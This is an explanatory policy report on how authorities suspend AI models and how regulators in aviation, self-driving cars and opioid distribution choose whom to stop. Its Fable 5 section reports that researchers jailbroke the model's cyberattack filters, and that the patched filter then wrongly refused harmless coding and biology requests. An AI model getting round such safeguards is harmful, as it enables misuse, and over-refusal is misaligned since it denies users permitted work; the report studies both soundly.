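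For ordinary failures such as a wrong dose or a biased hiring tool, the EU puts the most pressure on the integrator. A small software firm could lose its only product in 27 countries. It will have a much stronger reason to invest once the high-risk requirements apply, because they will give the authority specific things to check.

The EU's duties for developers are already in force. In the simplified safety game, a floor for the developer alone raised final safety from 0.5 to 0.75, but this may not mean the EU was right to start with developers, because the game treats safety as a single quality. The EU's duties mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. A developer could comply with all of them and still supply a model that confuses doses. Teichmann argues that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By that standard,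 the developer should also answer for the dose confusion if an ordinary test could have revealed it.

China's rules give whoever files a model the strongest reason to invest in compliance, because losing the filing would probably also stop every registered product that calls the model. The makers of those products have less to prove, but they still have a reason to choose a supplier that is unlikely to lose its filing. Because the tests are mostly about content, much of the investment probably goes into stopping models from producing forbidden text.

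The American framework puts pressure on developers of closed models with strong cyber abilities. For the developer in the earlier example, whose authorization earns $500 million a year, a 12-day wait (the time between GPT-5.6's limited preview and the reported green light) would cost at most about $16 million. That is a real incentive, but because the standard is secret, a developer doesn't know which test it might fail and may spend the money on lobbying instead of safeguards. It could also avoid the framework by releasing an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

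The FRONTIER Act would give developers a clearer target, but suspension under it would be a weak deterrent. A 90-day order would cost the same developer about $123 million. The secretary would have to issue more than eight consecutive orders, suspending the model for two years, before that cost matched the $1 billion of damage in the bill's definition. Suspension is better suited to stopping a catastrophe in progress than to making developers careful years in advance. The bill's annual audits and its fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its other rules would probably do more to make developers careful.

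The cloud company has the least to lose under all of these regimes. The EU's categories fit it poorly, China's tiers apply to whoever offers the service, and the American bills target developers. Of the plans compared here, only Microsoft's would have required the cloud company to hold a licence to run the most capable models.

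## What happens to customers when a model is cut off?

When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company shut both models down for every customer, most of whom had nothing to do with the government's concern.

### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

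Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way to get past those filters. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its cloud division sells access to Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

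Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees.

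This order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations on an approved list and for Anthropic's foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies, all of them American. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

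The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

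Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, but customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft waited longer. The restored service was slightly worse for some customers because the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also mentions complaints that the model refused basic questions about biology.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

The case shows how quickly a government can stop a model and what happens to the firms that depend on it. It can't show whether an authority would pick the right firm after an accident such as the overdose, because the government acted out of fear of misuse. No product built on Fable 5 had injured anyone, and Anthropic said that nobody had told it of a jailbreak with a harmful result.

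*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) lists unauthorized Chinese access among the administration's other worries. Officials had approved 111 organizations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials that it had added about 50 more. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos' level, which would explain why the government restricted only one company.

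Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. In its tests, all eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

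Several outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. Anthropic says that government testers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes the emergency harder to understand.

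Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, however, which also gave Moussouris the Amazon report. The comparison with weaker models also doesn't show what else a jailbreak of a stronger model might unlock. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities. Officials who had known about the weakness for one day could reasonably have feared that this was the start of one. That might justify a pause of a few days, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 from the public until July.

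Some of the order's sharpest critics favour regulation. A commentator in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, who has backed serious attempts at AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a new agency to review such claims and would not presume that Anthropic's are correct either. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and set out in statute.

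### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

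*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

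The main objection is that Fable 5's customers never received the model. They sent it questions and got answers, while its weights, the numbers that make it work, stayed on the provider's computers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a question releases the technology behind the answer. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

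The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

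Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyber weapon. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models themselves rather than dangerous answers. The regulation on military intelligence also fits poorly with an order that applied to Canadians. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements, and what criteria he would use to restore access.

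### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington and asked the court to set the order aside. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

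Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that might support it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It did not sue Anthropic, which would have had the obvious defence that it had obeyed a government order.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never decided whether access to a model is an export, and the department could try the same theory again. The controls lasted 18 days, but a federal lawsuit usually takes months, so a customer can realistically challenge a short suspension only if a judge will hear the case within days.

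### Why blameless customers pay

Legion could not have prevented the shutdown by being more careful, because it had no control over Fable 5's filters. The same would be true of the veterinary app if an authority suspended the model it shares with the hospital's assistant.

When a model is cut off, its customers can lose more than the developer. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay a developer $1,000 a day for a model worth $3,000 a day to them, and they have no substitute. An 18-day shutdown costs the developer $18 million in fees and costs its customers a net $36 million. A fine of $18 million would give the developer the same reason to be careful without costing the customers anything. The shutdown is worth the extra $36 million only if it prevents at least that much harm while it lasts.

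In June, some of the customers were working to reduce the danger the government feared. Mythos 5's users were looking for weaknesses in important software, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was testing them. Any delay in repairing software helps attackers who have other tools.

Authorities can often choose a narrower measure. Suppose 400 products use the model that confuses doses. Of these, 25 are for clinical care, and 10 of the 25 give dose advice.

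| Measure | Effect on the 400 products | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model | All 400 stop | Control over every copy |
| Block one function, dose advice | 10 lose that function | A filter that recognizes dose questions |
| Bar one use, clinical care | 25 stop, including some that only summarize notes | Knowledge of what each product is for |
| Allow one customer group, such as hospitals where pharmacists check doses | Products outside the group stop | A way to verify who belongs |
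| Move customers to a fallback model | All continue, some less well | A second model that works in each product |

Lutnick's first order restricted only foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't identify them. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, notes that blocking a country is technically simpler than blocking a nationality. The approved list of June 26 was easier to apply because Anthropic only had to let named organizations in. An authority that wants a narrow measure should first ask whether the developer can carry it out.

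Filters also block some harmless requests. Suppose users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly stops 2 percent of the others would block 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. Customers would still much prefer that to a cutoff that blocks all million requests.

Anthropic reduced this disruption by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A fallback model works well for a programmer, who can see that the answer is worse and try again. It is riskier in a hospital if the software firm has never tested the fallback on drug doses, because it may make different mistakes. The firm would have to run those tests before any suspension, when it has little commercial reason to pay for them.

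Advance notice helps customers switch in an orderly way. If an immediate shutdown would cost them $2 million in total and a shutdown with 30 days' notice would cost them $500,000, the notice would save them $1.5 million. It would be worth giving if the fault's expected harm is below $50,000 a day. Notice is harder to justify for a security weakness, because attackers would also learn how long they have to exploit it.

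Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while moderate help to attackers would call for narrower access and better logs. The government could temporarily restrict a model if people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and it could issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines for validating the threat. Under this scheme, the Amazon finding would have led to a patch if Anthropic's account is right, but might have justified an emergency order if the government's is. Somebody independent would still have to decide between the two accounts.

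### When a supplier cuts off its own customer

Suppliers can act against a single customer without affecting the others. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In tests it discussed sexual subjects at length and explained how to light matches. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OpenAI acted within about a week of the report, much faster than the 60 days Texas gives a firm to cure a violation.

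FoloToy stopped selling the bear and spent a week reviewing its safety. By November 28 the bear was for sale again (Malay Mail, 2025). Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that customers could now choose to run it on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. OpenAI had apparently restored access within weeks, but neither company confirmed this. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* adds that FoloToy's website now mentioned Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance.

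R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the consumer group's report, told Futurism that a week seemed short for such a review. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy calls the pause its own choice and says the group later retested the bear and found it "better behaved".

OpenAI may have been partly at fault, though it blamed its customer, FoloToy. Landymore reports that the bear gave sexual answers when it ran on GPT-4o, and tips on finding knives, pills and matches when it ran on a model from another developer, Mistral. Trouble with two unrelated models suggests that FoloToy's safeguards were weak. But the bear apparently improved after GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4o, which suggests that the old model contributed. FoloToy strengthened its filters at about the same time, so only swap tests like those in the overdose case could separate the two effects.

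A supplier that decides such a case alone has a reason not to run those tests. If the model was defective, the supplier may have to warn every other customer and face claims from some of them, whereas if the customer broke the rules, the supplier has enforced its policy. The customer can ask the supplier to reconsider or sue under the contract, but standard terms usually give suppliers wide freedom to suspend.

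A government can also ask a supplier to cut off a customer instead of ordering it to, which leaves the customer with no government order to challenge in court. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm's access to Mythos at the US government's request, several weeks before the June order. Other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

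Suppliers also have commercial reasons to cut customers off. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a coding tool company. Windsurf's chief executive complained that it got less than five days' notice. Anthropic didn't claim a safety reason, and one of its founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Another supplier with a commercial motive might claim a safety reason, and the customer would struggle to disprove it.

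Motives are no easier to judge when the complaint goes up the chain. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, and it does develop its own models. But it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Amazon could have stopped offering Fable 5 on its own cloud, which would have affected only its own customers.

A cut-off does less harm to a customer that can easily replace the supplier. FoloToy says that its toys don't rely on a single model provider by default, so losing OpenAI may have meant little more than the work of switching. That also makes the suspension a weak deterrent, because an unsafe toymaker could move to a less demanding supplier and keep selling the same toy.

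### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because every request went to computers that it or a cloud partner controlled. An open-weight model can run on any computer with enough power, without needing to contact its developer. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model, someone leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who had already downloaded the files kept them.

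Withdrawing a closed model may achieve little if an open one can do the same thing. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organized the open letter, as arguing that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws. If he is right, the shutdown took a tool away from defenders who used Fable 5, while attackers could switch to other models. The government would reply that Mythos' abilities were still unique, but that argument gets weaker as open models improve.

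Export controls are also harder to apply to open models, because the rules exempt software already widely available. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An ordinary authority or court can reach three kinds of firm.

Hosts run open models for customers who don't have the hardware, and they can stop serving a faulty version or replace it. Marketplaces such as Hugging Face can remove the files or attach a warning, which slows new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. Deployers can lose permission to use the model. If the hospital's assistant ran on a downloaded model, a health authority could order the hospital to turn off dose advice, just as it could with a hosted one. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

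How well cutting off a model works depends on why the model is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 organizations use an open model that mixes up drug doses. Hosts serve 700 of them, an authority can identify another 250 that run it themselves, and 50 are unknown. Acting through the hosts and known deployers would reach 95 percent of users, and most of the other 50 would stop voluntarily if they heard about the fault, because they don't want wrong doses. If the danger is that the model helps with cyberattacks, the 50 unknown users matter most, and they have no reason to cooperate.

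The same independence protects honest customers. If Legion had built its platform on a downloaded model, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would not have interrupted its work. Rasser warns that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards cheaper Chinese models. But a hospital that downloads its model to avoid a shutdown also has to find and install its own fixes. With a hosted model, the developer could correct the dose confusion for every hospital overnight.

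## How do other industries decide who loses a licence?

Airliners, self-driving taxis and prescription opioids also depend on chains of firms, and regulators have had to choose which firm to stop after serious harm. In each industry, the firms hold separate authorizations for separate jobs, so a regulator can often stop the job that failed and let the others continue.

### Separate approvals for one flight

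In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, its manufacture, each finished aircraft and the airline that flies it. The FAA also certifies repair shops, pilots and mechanics.

| Approval | What it covers | Who holds it | Nearest match in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Manufacturer | Approval of a model version |
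| Production certificate | Building copies of the design | Manufacturer | Permission to supply that version |
| Airworthiness certificate | Flying one particular aircraft | Aircraft's owner | Approval of the assistant as installed |
| Air carrier certificate | Running an airline | Airline | The hospital's operating licence |
| Repair station certificate | Repairing listed parts | Repair shop | Permission to modify the assistant |

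According to GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a type certificate does not by itself authorize anyone to operate an aircraft, which also requires an airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Production Certificates* explains that a manufacturer can apply for a production certificate only if it holds the design approval or a licence to use it. Once it has the certificate, it can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". Suspending the production certificate would stop new aircraft but leave existing ones in service, so the FAA has to ground those aircraft to protect their passengers.

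### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. New flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times because one sensor gave false readings. The aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing had designed MCAS to use only one, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

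Several firms had contributed to the crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the sensor to a Florida repair shop that had rebuilt it. A Lion Air mechanic installed it the day before the crash, and the photographs he gave as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, the crew faced the same fault and recovered by switching off power to the part that MCAS was moving, but the captain left that step out of the maintenance log. As with the model and the dose check in the overdose tests, either a sound sensor or a design that compared both sensors would probably have prevented the crash.

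The FAA first reminded pilots how to handle the fault, relying on them to make up for a flaw in the design. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

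Three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted, the FAA grounded the MAX. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), was based on wreckage and satellite data that indicated "some similarities" between the crashes. The agency had not established the cause of either crash but acted on the possibility that they shared one, much as a regulator might suspect a common defect after two overdoses.

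The order barred American airlines from flying the MAX and barred everyone from flying it in US territory, except for permitted flights without passengers, such as flights to storage. An FAA notice, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), listed 74 of the aircraft registered in the United States and 387 worldwide, with 59 operators. The airlines kept their certificates and could still fly their other aircraft. An airline that flew passengers on a MAX despite the order risked losing its certificate.

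Boeing kept its design and production approvals too, but the FAA's grounding of the MAX cost it far more than any fine would have. Boeing went on building the MAX until January 2020, when it paused for about four months. By the end of the grounding it had about 450 finished aircraft it couldn't deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). Airlines pay most of the price on delivery, and by early 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion.

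### What it took to fly again

The MAX was grounded for 20 months, although early predictions were that a simple software fix would return it to service quickly. Investigators and regulators identified seven safety issues, and the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how the agency worked through them. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight computers. The FAA audited the code, tested how airline crews coped with failures, and flew the changed aircraft. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in reviewing the new pilot training, and a board of experts not involved in the original approval reviewed Boeing's changes.

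The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX on November 18, 2020. Under the agency's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to make the required changes to each existing US aircraft before flying it again, and their pilots had to complete the new training. The FAA inspected each newly built MAX itself. The airlines, as deployers, had to do part of the repair even though the main design fault was upstream, with Boeing.

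The MAX has flown since then without another MCAS crash, but the grounding is a poor test of whether stopping an aircraft makes its manufacturer more careful in general. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA responded to this production fault by grounding similar aircraft for inspection and capping production at 38 aircraft a month. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the cap had reached 47 by the summer of 2026.

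### The work that the FAA had left to Boeing

The FAA delegates much of its checking to selected employees of the manufacturer, who remain on its payroll but are supposed to represent the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four instances in the MAX programme where such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one instance, four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that any of the four employees told the FAA.

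In 2013 another such employee went along with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have required more certification work and training. A model developer would have the same reason to call a major change a minor update if updates got less scrutiny.

The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained, concluding in 2021 that both had followed the established certification process. A rule that revokes approval only from firms that broke the process would therefore not have grounded the MAX. The inspector general also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

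The FAA responded by taking back one task it had delegated to Boeing. From 2019, its own inspectors, instead of Boeing's staff, issued the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The FAA began returning the task in September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It gave Boeing the whole task back from July 20, 2026, after finding that its own checks and Boeing's produced comparable results (FAA, 2026).

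Having Boeing and the FAA inspect in alternating weeks is an easy way to test whether a firm can be trusted with its own inspections, since a lax Boeing inspector would have found fewer faults than an FAA inspector. The test is weaker because Boeing's staff knew they were being tested. The FAA has kept more of the design approval work for itself. Before approving the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, it did or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

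### The repair shop that closed

Of the American firms in the chain behind the Lion Air crash, only the smallest, Xtra Aerospace, lost its certificate. Xtra had rebuilt the faulty sensor. On October 25, 2019, Indonesian investigators concluded that Xtra had probably calibrated the sensor wrongly, and FlightGlobal reported that the FAA revoked the firm's certificate the same day.

The FAA's legal grounds were different. According to the FAA (2019), Xtra had failed for almost ten years to keep the records its own manual required, and hadn't shown that it had the tools and trained staff to repair the parts on its list. The agency could prove these failures from documents without proving that Xtra caused the crash. Fierce Electronics reported that Xtra disagreed with the findings and insisted that losing its certificate didn't indicate it was responsible for the accident. But Xtra had waived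 its right to appeal as part of a settlement, so no court examined the case.

The repair shop, Xtra, closed while Boeing kept every certificate, which looks unfair. One defence is that other shops can calibrate sensors, whereas Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners. Xtra had also broken clear rules for years. But the same reasoning would let an authority close a small integrator over its paperwork while the developer of a defective model kept operating, unless the authority could also suspend use of the model, as a grounding order does for an aircraft.

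### Britain's split between software and service

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022), which advise on law reform in Britain, jointly recommended dividing responsibility for driverless car journeys between two organizations. Parliament adopted the plan in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024).

TransportXtra defines the "authorised self-driving entity" as the manufacturer or software developer that puts a vehicle forward for approval. This entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take over the driving, a separately licensed operator oversees the journey. The operator might have to maintain the vehicle, respond to breakdowns and deal with stranded passengers. One company can fill both roles, but it needs both permissions.

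The commissions base responsibility on control. A passenger can't stop a self-driving car from running a red light, so prosecuting the passenger would be unjust and wouldn't prevent it from happening again. The developer, however, can change the software in every car. According to the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the regulator's main job after bad driving is to work with the developer to keep the fault from recurring, though it can impose sanctions if needed. The operator has a separate role because safe software doesn't guarantee clean sensors or a prompt response when a car breaks down in a tunnel.

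The Act's penalties for the two roles look similar, but they correct different failures.

| Sanction | Developer of the driving system | Operator of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to comply | Correct software that runs red lights | Repair worn tyres on schedule |
| Notice to provide redress | Make up for harm the breach caused | Same |
| Fine | Yes | Yes |
| Changed conditions | Limit self-driving to motorways in daylight | Limit the service it may run |
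| Suspension or withdrawal | The approved vehicles lose permission to drive themselves | The firm may no longer oversee driverless journeys |

Much of the operators' scheme depends on later regulations, but the rules for developers are more complete. A suspension may be for a fixed period or indefinite, and the minister can lift it at any time (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, section 9). Except in urgent cases, a schedule to the Act requires the minister to give the developer notice and reasons and consider its reply before acting.

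Under the same schedule, a tribunal must allow an appeal if, for instance, the alleged traffic infraction never took place, or if the minister's decision was unreasonable or based on a mistaken fact (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). So the minister can act on an infraction by the vehicle without showing which line of code produced it. This suits complex software, but the minister could punish a developer for a rare event that no reasonable test would have revealed. The developer's main protection is the right to appeal an unreasonable decision. Separately, government inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

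The scheme is only partly in force. A minister can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and the government has been aiming to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The rules on permits for self-driving passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, except for the provision on fines for breaking a permit's terms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Britain therefore has no record yet of what happens when a developer loses its authorisation and its operators don't.

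### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

California suspended Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that both developed self-driving software and ran a taxi service with it in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had permitted Cruise to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission had permitted it to charge passengers.

The DMV had already used a milder measure. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its active fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed and kept operating.

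On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended both driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission suspended the passenger permit the same day. Cruise kept its permit to test with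 a safety driver.

Cruise disputed the DMV's account and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers concluded that staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing the dragging, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. They also found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings that day, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. By the lawyers' account, Cruise didn't deliberately cover up the dragging, but leaving officials to discover it for themselves is a weak defence.

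The way Cruise disclosed the incident almost certainly made the sanction worse, though it's hard to know by how much. The dragging resulted from a defect, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to correct it, so even a frank report might have led to a short suspension or another cut to the fleet. The fire engine case suggests that the DMV was willing to restrict the fleet when it trusted the company's information. Once it lost that trust, it had no sound basis for judging whether a smaller fleet would be safe.

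The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business. The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, the federal road safety agency $1.5 million, and federal prosecutors $500,000 for a false report. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had regained its California driverless permits, and cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. The suspension clearly hurt Cruise, but it was not the only reason for the closure.

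Passengers in San Francisco lost Cruise's service but could still take driverless taxis from Waymo, a rival whose permits the DMV left alone. If Waymo's cars had run on Cruise's software, the DMV would have had to either stop both fleets or leave cars with the pull-over fault on the road.

### Opioids and the registered chain

Federal law requires manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals and most prescribers to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) before handling controlled drugs. Until the drugs reach a patient, they may generally pass only between registrants. Each registration covers particular classes of drug, and a company needs a separate one for each main site. A pharmacy that loses its registration may therefore still sell drugs that aren't controlled, such as antibiotics, if its state licence remains in force.

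Each layer also has a duty to refuse. A prescriber may prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose, and a pharmacist who fills a prescription has a "corresponding responsibility" and can't rely on the doctor's signature alone. Distributors must look for suspicious orders and report them. The DEA can suspend a registration at once if it finds an imminent danger to the public. Otherwise it has to give the holder a chance to contest the charges before revoking the registration.

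In February 2012 the DEA suspended, with immediate effect, the registration of a warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, owned by Cardinal Health, one of the largest American drug distributors. The evidence was mostly sales figures. Between 2008 and 2011 the warehouse had sold more than 12 million doses of the opioid oxycodone to four pharmacies. Two were branches of the pharmacy chain CVS in Sanford, Florida. By the DEA's figures, they together ordered about 3 million doses in 2011, roughly 22 times as many per store as the average American pharmacy, which ordered 69,000.

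A federal judge refused Cardinal's request to block the suspension, and in May Cardinal accepted a two-year suspension at Lakeland. In October, after a hearing, the DEA revoked the registrations of the two CVS branches. Cardinal's other warehouses and CVS's other pharmacies kept their registrations. The Lakeland warehouse and the two pharmacies, two layers of the same supply chain, lost permissions because each had ignored the same warning.

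Cardinal's Lakeland warehouse served more than 2,000 customers, and most had done nothing wrong. Cardinal planned to supply them from a warehouse in Mississippi, and Lakeland could still ship other medicines. This limited the harm to patients but also made the suspension cheaper for Cardinal. The DEA had suspended the same warehouse in 2007, which evidently didn't deter Cardinal enough, even though it had paid $34 million to settle that case and others.

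The DEA has a harder time removing a distributor that lacks such a spare. In 2018 it tried to suspend Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, but a federal judge quickly blocked the suspension. An administrative judge recommended revocation in 2019, but the DEA didn't order it until May 2023, and then delayed the order's effect by 90 days. The two sides settled for $19 million in 2024, and the company stayed in business.

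### Did the opioid sanctions help?

No study isolates the effect of the Lakeland suspension. Even so, Florida is the best place to look for evidence, because state and federal authorities acted against clinics, doctors, pharmacies and distributors there within a short time. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices were in Florida.

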